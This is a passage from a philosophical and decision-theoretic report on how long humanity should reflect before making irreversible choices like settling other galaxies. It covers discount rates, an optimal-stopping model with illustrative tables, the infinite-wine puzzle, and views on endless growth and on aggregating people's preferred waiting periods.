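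An anti-realist can reply that impatience is a preference like any other. No fact makes it wrong to care more about this century than the next, so his impatience should count unless he rejects it himself.

Suppose a woman spends most of her pay in the first week of every month, regrets it, and has her bank move part of it into a locked account. She also wants humanity to decide quickly what to do with the galaxies, because she can't bear open questions, and she wishes she were more patient. Ramsey would ignore her impatience because it is a defect, and the anti-realist would ignore it because she doesn't want to act on it. They would probably also agree about a smoker who wishes not to crave cigarettes.

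They disagree about someone who endorses his impatience, and Ramsey himself is an example. In a 1925 talk, he said he saw the world in perspective, with people in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time. The world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that was so far off that its present value "at compound discount" was almost nothing. He didn't regret this attitude and found that it made life more enjoyable.

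The later Ramsey could tell the earlier one to imagine people in the distant future as vividly as he imagined his friends. If his impatience then faded, it would have come from a failure of imagination, and his own standards would allow him to drop it. If it didn't fade, the later Ramsey could still call it indefensible, but an anti-realist would take that as expressing a different attitude. Parfit's arrow would persuade someone who already believes that distance in space doesn't matter and can't say why time is different. It would have less force against the Ramsey of 1925, who was at least consistent, since he cared less about what was distant in either space or time.

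The anti-realist reply seems right for anyone who bases the length on people's wishes. Uncomfortably, this means that a very short reflection could be justified if enough people endorsed a 3% rate. But they should first see what that rate implies. Someone who accepts valuing a benefit ten years away at 74% of a present one may be appalled to value a benefit a thousand years away at one part in 7 trillion, and if so, they don't endorse a constant 3% rate. Endorsed impatience should also count for more in decisions about a person's own life than in decisions about other people's. Someone can choose to enjoy a holiday this summer rather than wait, but the people who would live with a rushed decision about the galaxies haven't agreed to that person's discount rate.

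Most people have probably never asked themselves whether they endorse their impatience. In *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2022) found that people who were unsure of their choices between earlier and later rewards were twice as likely to revise them after advice from professional economists. Treating such tentative choices as settled wishes would be a mistake. How much thought a person needs before her endorsement counts is part of the wider problem of choosing an ideal process of reflection, but an hour spent studying the table of discount rates would be a reasonable start.

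### Asking people directly

Few if any surveys ask people how long humanity should reflect before it makes irreversible choices. Existing surveys ask about pollution deaths, cash, vouchers, or people's own lives and personalities. Someone could want $50 today rather than next year and still want humanity to wait a thousand years before settling other galaxies, so we can't infer from these answers how long a period of reflection they would choose.

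A survey could adapt the format that Cropper and colleagues used:

> Suppose people will soon be able to send ships to settle other galaxies. Once the ships leave, nobody can call them back or change their instructions. Under Plan A, they leave in 10 years. Under Plan B, they leave in 200 years, and people use the extra time to discuss what the ships should do. The plans are equally safe, and medicine and everyday life continue the same way under both. Plan B has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing a mistake that most people would regret. Which plan would you choose?

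Researchers would randomly vary the 200-year delay and the 1 in 10 chance of avoiding a mistake, then work out how much delay people accept for a given chance. Stating the chance would mean that answers don't depend on people's guesses about how much their values might change, which the end-of-history illusion could distort. Keeping safety and medicine the same under both plans would remove two good reasons to hurry that are unrelated to pure time preference.

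They should also ask whether people would still choose Plan B if the discussion were certain not to change the decision. Anyone who said yes would want something from the period besides a better decision. They could also ask people who chose Plan A whether they wished they were more willing to wait, to separate those who endorse their impatience from those who regret it.

Given what Frederick found, researchers would need several wordings, including one in which the ships leave in 200 years unless people vote to send them sooner. They would also need a large sample, which is feasible because *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* reports a survey of nearly 10,000 British adults about health and flood-protection policies whose benefits come at different times. Few people will have thought about galaxies before the survey, so it would be worth asking some of them again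 after a weekend of discussion, like the one in Dallas.

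## Working out a length from returns and costs

We have no survey that asks people how long humanity should reflect, but we can work out what length would follow from different assumptions about what they want. The model here is the report's own and is only an illustration. Its cost rates come from the earlier estimates, but its other numbers are invented.

Suppose a decision made today would produce an outcome worth *V* a year from then on. If people reflect for *T* years first, the outcome will be better by

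*G*(1 − e^(−*kT*))

a year. *G* is the most that reflection could ever add, so this is a curve with a ceiling, and *k* is how fast people approach it. With *k* = 0.1, they close about a tenth of the remaining gap each year and half of it in seven years. With *k* = 0.001, closing half takes nearly 700 years.

The cost rate is *c*, and it includes any pure time preference.

The model counts the value of life during the wait as a fraction *f* of *V*. If *f* is 0, people get none of what is at stake until they decide. That is roughly true of settling other galaxies, if what matters is the lives people would lead there. If *f* is 1, a year of waiting is as good as a year after an immediate decision. That is roughly true of the same choice for people alive now, whose lives go on as usual either way.

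### Deriving the formula

After *T* years, people can ask whether one more year of reflection is worth having. In that year the outcome improves by about *Gk*e^(−*kT*), and they enjoy the improvement in every later year. At a cost rate of *c*, an extra benefit of 1 a year forever is worth 1/*c*, or about 33 at 3%. In exchange, they put up with another year of waiting, worth *fV*, when they could have had a year of the outcome as it already stands. They should stop when the gain equals the loss:

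*Gk*e^(−*kT*) / *c* = *V*(1 − *f*) + *G*(1 − e^(−*kT*))

Collecting the terms that contain e^(−*kT*) and taking logarithms gives the best period:

*T*\* = (1/*k*) × ln[*G*(*k* + *c*) / (*c*(*V*(1 − *f*) + *G*))]

If the result is negative, the best period is zero.

In the numerator, *G* is how much there is to gain from reflection. Dividing *k* + *c* by *c* compares the speed of learning with the cost of delay. *V*(1 − *f*) + *G* is how much worse a year of waiting is than a year of the best outcome reflection could reach. The logarithm appears because each year closes only a share of the remaining gap, and 1/*k* converts the result to years. Doubling the fraction in the square brackets adds about seven years when *k* is 0.1 and about 693 years when *k* is 0.001.

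When *f* is 0, the formula implies that reflection should continue as long as another year improves the outcome by a larger percentage than the cost rate. According to Bostrom, Binder found a similar rule in 2021 for launching a superintelligence, under which the launch should wait until the yearly percentage improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk.

Bostrom's formula for the launch date is a special case of this one. In his example of a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, *G* is the half of the benefits that is at risk, *c* is the death rate before the launch, and *f* is only about 0.06, because people could live so much longer after it. With these values, the formula gives 9.4 years, the same as his.

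### Why high stakes don't lengthen the wait

If *V* and *G* both become a thousand times larger, *T*\* stays the same. *With the future of the world in your hands*, an EA Forum essay about how long to think before a momentous decision, finds the same thing in a similar model. A bigger prize increases both the value of thinking and the loss from each year without the prize, and the two effects cancel out.

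The stakes do matter when the cost of waiting is a fixed sum, like the $2,000 a month that the woman with the farm was losing. In one of the essay's examples, someone can win or lose $1 million on a question, and thinking about it full time means giving up a salary of $50,000 a year. Her chance of being right starts at 50% and can rise to 95%, and half of that rise would come in the first ten years. She should think for 3.3 years. With $10 million at stake and the same salary, she should think for about 36 years.

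Delay loses a share of the galaxies rather than a fixed amount, so the size of the stakes is not by itself a reason to reflect for longer, though supporters of a long reflection often stress it. The case for a long wait has to rest on a low rate of loss or on how much people still have to learn.

### Three people and two speeds of learning

Suppose *V* and *G* are both 0.5, so that perfect reflection would double the value of the outcome, and *f* is 0. For an impatient person with a cost rate of 3% and *k* = 0.1, the formula gives

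*T*\* = 10 × ln[(0.5 × 0.13) / (0.03 × 1)] = 10 × ln 2.17 = 7.7 years

The table gives the rounded results for three cost rates.

| Cost rate | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (an impatient person) | 8 years | 0 |
| 0.07% (a patient person with a life expectancy of 1,400 years) | 43 years | 194 years |
| One in a billion (the impersonal view) | 177 years | 13,100 years |

If people learn quickly, even an almost negligible cost rate doesn't support a very long reflection. The impersonal cost rate is 30 million times lower than the impatient person's, but the wait is only about 23 times as long. Each tenfold fall in the cost rate adds only 23 years to the wait, because after a century or so hardly anything is left to find.

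When learning is slow, the impatient person stops reflecting at once, because a year of reflection improves the outcome by about 0.1% but loses 3%. On the impersonal view, slow learning instead calls for a much longer reflection of 13,100 years, close to the 10,000 that MacAskill once described. This result requires that the outcome available today has only half the value of the best one, and that people gain a thousandth of the remaining value every year for 13 millennia.

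The patient person in the table has a far longer life ahead of her than anyone alive now. Someone who cares as much about later years but faces today's average 0.8% chance of dying each year should wait 19 years if she learns quickly and not at all if she learns slowly.

### When life goes on as usual

Setting *f* to 1 makes waiting much easier to accept. People then lose only the time they could have spent enjoying the improved outcome.

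| Cost rate | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 years | 33 years |
| 0.07% | 50 years | 887 years |
| One in a billion | 184 years | 13,800 years |

The impatient person's answers change from 8 to 15 years and from 0 to 33 years. On the impersonal view, *f* hardly matters because a year without the galaxies was already a trivial loss.

The formula finds the best length of reflection, but it doesn't show how much better that length is than the alternatives. For an impatient slow learner, the best length is 33 years, but she values that plan only 1.2% more than deciding today. By the end of it, she has found only about 3% of what there is to find. If a year of waiting were even 4% worse than a year after an immediate decision, she should decide at once.

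When *f* is 1, *G* also drops out of the formula, which becomes (1/*k*) × ln[(*k* + *c*)/*c*]. People would wait just as long for a tiny improvement as for a huge one, because waiting doesn't make their lives worse in the meantime. That assumption is realistic for a person who thinks about her values in the evenings, but less realistic for a world that has to prevent anyone from sending ships. Even a small yearly cost of enforcement would bring *G* back into the formula.

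### Returns that never run out

Now suppose there is no ceiling, and reflecting for *T* years adds 0.05 × ln(1 + *T*) to the yearly value of the outcome. With *V* = 0.5 and *f* = 0, people should stop when

(1 + *T*) × (10 + ln(1 + *T*)) = 1/*c*

There is no simple formula for *T* here, but a computer can find it by trial and error.

| Cost rate | Best period with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2 years |
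| 0.07% | 97 years |
| One in a billion | 36 million years |

Changing the curve alters the length by a few years for the impatient person, but on the impersonal view the length increases from a few centuries or millennia to 36 million years.

At a high cost rate, people stop before the part where the curves diverge most, but at a very low one they continue until another year adds very little, so the best length depends on the far end of the curve. If returns have a ceiling, the value of another year shrinks exponentially, and a tenfold fall in the cost rate adds a fixed number of years, which is 23 with fast learning and about 2,300 with slow learning. If returns are logarithmic, the thousandth year is still worth a tenth as much as the hundredth, and the same fall makes the best period nearly ten times as long.

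After 13,100 years of reflection, slow learning with a ceiling would have added 0.50 to the yearly value of the outcome, and logarithmic learning 0.47. But with the ceiling, all further discoveries would add about 0.000001, while with logarithmic learning another 36 million years would add 0.40. The evidence on how people change their minds covers periods from minutes to generations, so we can't use it to determine which to expect.

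For someone who takes the impersonal view, the argument that it's better to wait too long than to stop too soon works only if each year of waiting loses one billionth of the value. At that rate, if she waits 36 million years and there was a ceiling, she loses less than 4% of the value, whereas if she stops after 13,100 years and there wasn't one, she ends up with about a quarter less than she could have had. Adding Ord's guess about natural hazards, a one in a million chance of catastrophe each year, cuts the best period from 36 million years to about 48,000. At that level of danger, a civilization that waited 36 million years would almost certainly not survive to make the decision.

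### Stopping on evidence instead of on a date

The formula gives a date that people could fix in advance, but they will learn things during the reflection that affect when they should end it. Mathematicians study such problems in the theory of optimal stopping, which grew out of work on statistical testing in the 1940s. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* includes the problems of when to accept an offer for a house and when to stop proofreading a manuscript if each reading and each remaining misprint costs money.

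In *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, Chow and Robbins (1961) considered someone who pays for each new observation and can keep the best one so far. Suppose a philosopher thinks up moral principles one at a time. Each is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and each takes effort worth 2 points. By their rule, she should stop at the first principle that scores at least 80, because once she has an 80, another try would improve her score by 2 points on average, which only matches the effort. She will need five tries on average, and her expected score after subtracting the effort is 80 points. She needs to be able to tell how good each principle is and to know how scores are distributed, but she doesn't need to know beforehand how long she will search.

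Her rule looks only one step ahead. Chow and Robbins proved that, under some technical conditions, such a rule is the best possible in what they called the monotone case. In this case, once another step isn't worth its cost, no later step will be either. Both curves in the model fit this case because each year of reflection adds less than the one before.

Real reflection may not be so orderly. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, gives an example in which the return is 1 from stopping now, 0 from stopping after one step, and 2 from stopping after two. Someone who looks only one step ahead stops now and misses the higher return. The chapter also points out that this rule can err only by stopping too early, since continuing is right whenever looking one step ahead favours it. People who give up on a moral question because the last decade of debate achieved nothing could be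 making this mistake.

Waiting could also make sense if a better way of reflecting is coming. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that superintelligence would probably improve people's ability to reflect, and that a better decision-maker is worth waiting for before making extremely big decisions. In the model, this improvement would be a rise in *k*. The impatient slow learner should normally decide at once. But if she knew that *k* would rise from 0.001 to 0.1, she should wait if the rise was less than about 6.7 years away, and then reflect for almost eight more years.

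Uncertainty about the speed of learning is another reason not to fix a date. Suppose the patient person thinks *k* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. The corresponding periods are 43 and 194 years, but the best compromise is about 45 years, well short of the midpoint of 118. By then she will have found nearly everything if she learns quickly, so the gain from continuing, averaged over both possibilities, is too small to justify going on. But after 45 years, she should be able to tell which kind of learner she is. If she has found less than a twentieth of what she hoped for, she is a slow learner and should continue for about 150 more years.

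### Where the calculation goes wrong

Most of the inputs are guesses. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate too much on the specific numbers in his timing paper. *With the future of the world in your hands* warns that the choice of constants greatly affects its results, and calls its ten-year half-life for learning very optimistic.

Which guesses matter most depends on the person. When *f* is 0, an impatient person should wait only if reflection could supply more than 23% of the value of the best outcome, or more than 97% if she learns slowly. If reflection could supply only 5% of that value rather than half, a fast learner's wait would fall from 8 years to 0 at a cost rate of 3%, but only from 177 years to 154 on the impersonal view. So an impatient person mostly needs to know whether she could be badly wrong, while someone who takes the impersonal view mostly needs to know how quickly people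 learn and whether they ever finish, which is much harder to find out.

The model also assumes that more reflection never makes people's judgement worse. *The Long (Self-)Correction* objects that the idea of a long reflection seems to treat lack of time to think as humanity's main problem, when the deeper problem is that humans themselves aren't safe. Extra centuries could do harm if people have biases that thinking doesn't remove, or if a static society slowly corrupts their reasoning.

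Even a very small harm from reflection would change the results. Suppose each year of reflection also makes the outcome worse by 0.001, a thousandth of the best value reflection could reach when its returns have a ceiling. Even on the impersonal view, the best period would fall from 177 years to 39 with fast learning and from 13,100 years to 0 with slow learning. With logarithmic returns, it would fall from 36 million years to 49. A proposal to reflect for thousands of years therefore depends on there being almost no such harm, and nobody could measure a decline this slow over a few years.

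*When More Is Less* found that language models' accuracy first rose and then fell as they reasoned for longer. The best length was greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. People's moral judgement may not follow the same pattern, but this finding is a reason not to assume that longer reflection is always at least as good as shorter reflection.

The hardest problem for the model is that reflection can change the values by which people measure *G*. Suppose a man loves wilderness and would leave most galaxies untouched. If he decides now, he values the outcome at 0.5. After decades of reflection, he would care most about large, happy populations and would settle every galaxy he could. His later self would say that reflection had raised the value of the outcome from 0.5 to 1, so *G* is 0.5. With that *G*, he should reflect for 43 years if he learns quickly and is as patient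 as the woman with 1,400 years to live. But his present self would value the settled galaxies at only 0.1, so *G* is −0.4 and he should decide today.

More precise inputs wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the two selves use different scales. A point on one isn't worth any particular number of points on the other, so averaging them wouldn't mean much. If the man's goal is to act on his idealized values, he can use his later self's scale. But if those values are under-defined, he has to pick one version of them before he can calculate how long to reflect. If he only wants better information about how to protect wilderness, his scale stays fixed and the formula works.

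The formula also assumes that people reflect in order to reach a decision, and that waiting is never better than the best outcome they could reach. Someone who loves reflection itself might value a year of it more than a year after an immediate decision, which would make *f* greater than 1. With *V* = *G* = 0.5 and fast learning, even a person with a 3% cost rate would wait about 38 years if *f* were 1.9. If *f* were 2, a year of waiting would be as good as a year of the best possible outcome, the denominator would be zero, and the formula would no longer give a finite length.

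## Whether a wish to keep growing calls for reflection without end

The formula gives no finite length when people value a year of reflection as highly as a year of the best outcome it could lead to. Someone who wants to keep growing may seem bound to value reflection that highly forever. However wise she becomes, she will still want to learn and change, so it is hard to see when she would want humanity to stop reflecting and decide.

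### The argument from growth

The case for an open-ended period starts from people's wish to keep growing. This wish is open-ended because people don't want to reach a final state and stay there. An irreversible decision about the long-term future would impose the values they happened to hold when they made it. If they had waited another century, they would have grown further and might have decided differently. That would be true whether they decided after a hundred years or a million, so any final decision frustrates the wish to grow, and people should postpone such decisions forever.

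Many people could find support in their own lives for reflection without end. Suppose that at 20 a woman would have chosen to fill the galaxies with monasteries, at 40 with large families, and now, at 60, with untouched wilderness. At 40 and again at 60, she was relieved that nobody had let her younger self decide. She can expect to be relieved at 80 that nobody let her choose the wilderness.

Her relief is weaker evidence than it looks. She judges her earlier plans by the values she has now, so she would prefer her current plan whichever way her values had changed. If she had started with wilderness and ended with monasteries, she would have been just as relieved. Her history is a good reason to expect her values to change again, but at 20, when she wanted monasteries, she might not have called the changes since then growth.

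No stage of growth would complete the wish to keep growing. But if growing is like going for a walk, a person already has what she wants on any day that she is growing. An irreversible decision frustrates her wish only if it stops her from growing afterwards, and most decisions don't.

### Reflecting further without putting everything off

The argument starts from the wish that people should always be able to reflect further, and ends with a different wish, that they should never make a major decision. A man who always wants food in the cupboard still wants to eat, and he can eat every day as long as he keeps restocking it.

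People also do much of their growing by making decisions and living with them. A couple who put off having children until they had finished developing as people would miss what they would have learned from being parents. If humanity postponed every major decision, it would lose one of the main ways people change.

Someone who wants to keep growing has a strong reason to refuse commitments that would prevent it, such as a drug that fixed her opinions for life or a constitution that nobody could amend. She has much less reason to refuse a decision that only closes off an option. A woman who sells her farm can't get it back, but she can go on learning for the rest of her life. At most, the wish to keep growing supports renewable waiting periods and a permanent ban on fixing anyone's values.

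A defender of the open-ended period can reply that the farm is too easy a case, because some decisions can't be reversed. Once ships leave for distant galaxies, nobody can call them back, so someone who wants humanity's largest choices to remain open would have to keep the ships at home.

But keeping the ships at home doesn't keep the choice open forever either, because the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies out of reach. A society that never decided would leave them empty permanently, just as if it had chosen to.

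People could also divide the decision. If they sent ships to one galaxy in a thousand, they would leave the choice open for the other 99.9%, though news from the settlers would take millions of years to arrive. The ships could carry people rather than a fixed plan, and those people could go on reflecting. Some things would still be irreversible, such as those galaxies being inhabited at all, but the people there would keep growing.

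Even if the ships carried a fixed plan, people at home could keep growing. They would lose only the chance to apply their later insights to those galaxies. Someone who minds losing that chance wants the decision to be as wise as possible, which is a wish to avoid mistakes. That wish is a good reason to wait, but only while another year improves the decision enough to make up for the delay. It would justify waiting forever only if this were true of every year.

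### A wine that never stops improving

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but this wine gets better every year, forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces his question.

Suppose the owner is immortal and loses nothing by waiting. There is no best year to drink the wine, because it would always be better a year later. If she keeps waiting for that reason, she never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it after one year. For example, suppose the wine is worth 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1) points after *n* years.

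| When she drinks it | What she gets |
|---|---|
| After 1 year | 50 |
| After 9 years | 90 |
| After 99 years | 99 |
| After 999 years | 99.9 |
| Never | 0 |

The longer she waits, the closer she gets to 100, but if she waits forever she gets nothing. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a paper on infinite choices, studies this pattern, in which steps that each look reasonable lead to a result far worse than the one they seemed to be approaching. It adds that people in such cases are open to a money pump, even though nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences.

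*The Number Choosing Game* reduces the problem to a single choice. A player names any finite number and receives that much of whatever she values. For any number she names, a larger one would have been better, so there is no best choice.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) cites Pollock's wine and adds a case in which waiting is unpleasant. Each day, God offers a man two extra days in Heaven later if he will first spend one more day in Hell. Each offer is a good one, so he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell. A society that always reflected for another year would keep learning how to use the galaxies without ever using them, and it would resemble this man if life during the wait was worse than the life it was preparing for.

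Real reflection is unlikely to be quite like this, because people lose something by waiting. Suppose they get nothing from the galaxies until they decide, and each year of delay is as bad as making the outcome 0.07% worse. To justify waiting forever, the outcome would have to keep improving by at least 0.07% a year. After 20,000 years it would have to be over a million times as good as the outcome available today, and after 40,000 years over a trillion times. If the loss from delay is steady and there is any limit to how good the outcome can be, there is a best time to stop, unless people value the waiting as highly as the outcome.

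The puzzle still matters because the loss may be too small for anyone to notice. People would then face the wine owner's choice every year and could keep making the same mistake.

### Ways to stop

The owner could settle for a wine that is good enough. Whether this solves the problem depends on what she wants. *How to think about satisficing* (Tucker, 2016) separates two ways of choosing less than the best. A person may aim at the best and stop short because something else counts against it, such as a guest already at the door. Or she may choose what is good enough because it already gives her what she really wants. Tucker counts only the second as satisficing.

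In Pollock's example, the owner loses nothing by waiting, so there is no outside reason to open the bottle, such as a guest arriving. But if she only wants a superb wine with dinner, she can drink it at 90 points without losing anything she cares about, whereas no bottle will ever be good enough if she wants the best wine possible.

The same applies to the galaxies. Someone who wants a flourishing future without great cruelty can stop reflecting once she is confident of getting it. No amount of growth would be enough for someone with an open-ended wish to grow, but she can still accept a good enough plan for the ships, because she can keep growing after they leave.

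Another solution is a binding commitment. The owner could have a lawyer deliver the bottle in 99 years with instructions to open it. Two hundred years would be better, but either is far better than never opening it. Arntzenius and colleagues think that people who can't bind themselves may end in disaster without having been irrational, so the disaster doesn't count against standard decision theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it.

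Whoever is right about that, humanity would find it difficult to bind itself to a limit on reflection. Each generation could extend the period, as Bostrom's swimmer keeps putting off getting into the cold water, and people who want later generations to grow may be reluctant to restrict those generations' choices.

White (2017) suggests that people facing a series of choices should judge each one by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, even if they never committed to one. His example is the self-torturer, who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can turn the current up by a step too small to feel and collect $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Every step looks worthwhile, yet he ends up in such agony that he would give back all the money to be free of it.

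People who had been reflecting for a thousand years could apply this test even if nobody had planned how the reflection would end. At the start, it might have been reasonable to plan to stop after a thousand years, or after two centuries without a serious correction, but not to plan to add one more year every time. The test rules out reflecting forever, but it doesn't set an exact stopping point, because many plans pass it.

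Pollock later doubted that rational planning should aim at the best plan. In *Against Optimality*, he imagines an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the nearer office looks best until the robot considers delivering it to the further one and then recharging its battery. This second plan is better than the short trip alone, but worse than the short trip followed by recharging. Since someone can almost always improve a plan by adding another useful task, there is usually no best plan, but it would be absurd to conclude that the robot should never adopt a plan.

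Pollock's (2005) alternative is to adopt a plan if it improves on the plans one already has, and to keep looking for improvements. He describes decision-making as a process that never terminates and has no precise target. The robot reflects without end, but it delivers documents the whole time. People could make most decisions this way. The ships are an exception, because nobody can revise their plan after they leave.

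### Whether anyone could want to grow forever

The argument from growth also assumes that people would never tire of growing. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearable. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir that stopped her ageing. She has been 42 for 300 years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she has become bored, cold and withdrawn. She refuses another dose and dies.

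Williams explains her state by the loss of her categorical desires, which are the desires that give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a symphony. Other desires, such as wanting one's teeth not to hurt, matter only if the person is going to be alive anyway. Williams thinks that a person whose character stays much the same will eventually run out of categorical desires. If her character changes enough for her to keep finding new ones, it is no longer clear that the life ahead offers what she now wants from staying alive.

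The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that people don't tire of many pleasures. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can may not want to climb it again. But people return to music, good food, sex and prayer throughout their lives, and with enough variety and time in between they might do so forever. Fischer also points out that people's characters change during ordinary lives. If they change gradually and for reasons they accept, they can still look forward to what comes afterwards.

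In later work with Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, Fischer compares the fear of boredom to imagining a library with a large but finite number of books. An immortal reader would finish them all, but only if nobody wrote new ones. This matters for the long reflection too, because a society that prevented most major changes might write fewer new books.

If Williams is right, the wish to keep growing will eventually either fade or belong to someone whose aims have little in common with the present person's. An anti-realist who bases the length of reflection on people's present wishes would then have little reason to make humanity wait for that later person's growth. The figure of 300 years comes from Čapek's play, which is not evidence of when this would happen. The argument is also about individuals, whereas humanity keeps having children, to whom everything is new.

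Fischer makes endless growth more plausible, but his examples don't give a reason to wait forever, since people can enjoy music or prayer without postponing anything. So someone can accept his reply, look forward to growing for a million years, and still want the galaxies settled in the first century.

### Open-minded and conservative reflection

Reflection can also go on forever because it never produces an answer. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor explains how this could happen even in his ideal retreat, with its AI adviser and simulated copies. The person in the retreat decides which questions to ask, which experiments to run and when to finish. At the end, she must give the adviser a precise statement of her values.

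Most people fall between the conservative and open-minded extremes. Someone at the conservative extreme has already made up her mind, so she has nothing to gain from the retreat. Someone at the open-minded extreme favours no view over another, so she can't produce a statement of values. To write one, she has to become more conservative as she approaches the end of the retreat, by turning some of her opinions into convictions that she protects from further change.

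A moral realist would know, at least in principle, to form convictions once she saw the right answers. An anti-realist may never see anything that settles the matter. Gloor compares her to someone who sets out to become ideally fit and discovers that marathon runners and sprinters are both fit in different ways. More study won't show her which is *really* fit. She may feel drawn to one kind of fitness, or she may not mind which she pursues. He thinks that doing good impartially can likewise be spelled out in several defensible ways.

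Waiting to form convictions doesn't avoid the need for judgement either. Before she starts reflecting, she has to decide who else to invite, whether to enhance her mind and in what order to hear the arguments, and each choice may affect the result. Gloor asks why, if she can make those decisions now, she can't also form some moral convictions now. She probably knows more about kindness and fairness than about how to design a series of virtual-reality experiments.

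A long process also has dangers that a short one mostly avoids. She might enjoy an experiment with pleasure so much that she spends centuries in it and forgets her ideals. She might be persuaded by an argument that exploits a quirk of the human mind. Other people might simulate her retreat to find ways of influencing her conclusions, and an adviser designed to be neutral might still push her in some direction. If such dangers had a 1% chance of corrupting her values each century, she would have about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 years with her values intact and practically no chance of getting through a million.

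One reader told Gloor that he was too confused about subjects like consciousness to form moral convictions safely. He preferred to wait until technology made him more intelligent, and he didn't see how he could stop a persuasive argument from changing his mind later. Gloor answered that a conviction is little more than confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that it is fine to be wrong about this occasionally. He agreed that they should both put off deciding about consciousness, which he didn't consider urgent. But he thought the question of whether to live for oneself or for others was urgent, and that people could start working on it without a superintelligent adviser.

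By this standard, the decision about what to do with the galaxies is a good candidate for delay, because it isn't urgent and depends heavily on which kinds of beings are conscious. But Gloor also describes a bad reason for delay. Someone who never practises forming convictions will always feel unready to form them, and will mistake that feeling for a sign that it is too early. People who grew up during a long reflection could easily make this error.

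### Choosing which future self to trust

Carlsmith doubts that any process of idealization has special authority. Even full information may not settle what a person values. A version of Carlsmith who knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and he might want to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He could explain only that this is a bit like happiness, though nobody would be conscious. The present Carlsmith could fill the world with happy puppies instead. More facts wouldn't tell him whether his all-knowing self had discovered something precious or lost his way.

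He could instead choose the process he already prefers. But he may be torn between several, and his preference may be mistaken. If he chooses the process that an idealized version of himself would prefer, he has to decide how to idealize himself, which is the problem he was trying to solve. A group that can't agree on how to vote has the same problem if someone proposes settling the disagreement by a vote.

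Choosing a longer period of reflection doesn't settle how long is enough. Suppose Carlsmith decides that his values are whatever ten copies of him would endorse after thinking for a thousand years. He could have chosen a hundred copies or a billion years instead, and a longer process might always catch a mistake that a shorter one missed. He therefore compares the search for an ideal process to a contest to name the largest number. The same difficulty arises in *The Number Choosing Game*. Anyone who proposes a million years because it is more ideal than a thousand has to explain why a billion wouldn't be better still.

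Carlsmith concludes that people can't spend forever trying to figure out what some better version of themselves would think. They can treat their possible future selves as advisers, but at some point they have to choose whom to listen to, and that choice partly creates the person whose values they will live by. He admits he hasn't fully worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one.

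This doesn't mean they should choose today. The galaxy-brained adviser can at least tell them what the options are, and a person who understands her options can make the choice more fully her own. Carlsmith also allows that different processes might lead to similar values. Even if they don't, almost all of a person's plausible future selves may agree that some outcomes would be terrible. A fairly short reflection could then rule out the worst plans for the galaxies, though even a million years might not be enough to choose between the best ones.

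### The danger of missing a moral revolution

The best reason to keep reflecting is that earlier generations would have been wrong to stop. Gloor points out that moral attitudes have changed enormously, and that intelligent people who otherwise seemed decent often failed to notice moral catastrophes around them. If Pennsylvania's Quakers had settled the galaxies in 1700, they might have taken slavery with them. Unless people have reached the limit of moral understanding, later generations may be as horrified by something almost everyone accepts today as people now are by slavery.

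Gloor mentions the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham as a counterexample in a footnote. By the late eighteenth century, Bentham supported equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery, defended the interests of animals, and argued in an essay he left unpublished that homosexual acts should be decriminalised. He reached these views in a single lifetime, so perhaps careful people can quickly reach most of the conclusions that longer reflection would lead them to.

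But a society that made its decision in 1780 would have followed the majority, not Bentham. His contemporaries could not reliably have known that later generations would side with him rather than with someone else who held unusual views. We have the same problem today, and we tend to remember Bentham because we agree with him. His example suggests that much of a long reflection would go into persuading people of things somebody had already worked out.

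An anti-realist also has to ask by whose standards these revolutions were improvements. The Quakers came to reject slavery because of a rule they already accepted, so she can say that more reflection would have served them by the standards they held in 1700, but she can't say that of every change. Someone who wants today's values to improve in ways she would recognize has a reason to wait for corrections like the Quakers', but not for whatever people might believe in a million years.

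The risk of missing a moral correction can justify a long wait without justifying an endless one. Suppose moral revolutions happen at random, about once a century on average. The chance of going three hundred years without one would then be about 5%. If people spent three centuries exposing themselves to new arguments and unfamiliar ways of life, and found nothing comparable to the case against slavery, they would have fairly good evidence that such discoveries had become rarer. Three centuries without such a discovery would be much weaker evidence in a society that discouraged dissent, since people there might have stopped looking.

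## Choosing one period for people who want different lengths

Even if everyone worked out how long they wanted humanity to wait before settling other galaxies, they wouldn't all want the same length. Imagine that 100 people have done so, with these invented results:

| Waiting period wanted | Number of people |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| 5 years | 30 |
| 30 years | 20 |
| 300 years | 10 |
| No end | 10 |

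If these people make the decision together, they can have only one waiting period, and its length depends heavily on the rule they use to choose it.

### Counting the same wishes in different ways

If the people line up from most impatient to most patient, the two in the middle both want five years, so the median is five years. The average is undefined because ten of the answers aren't numbers. Leaving those ten people out gives an average of about 42 years, but it ignores the people who want to wait longest. If each of them named 1,000 years instead, the average would be about 138 years, and if each named a million, it would be more than 100,000.

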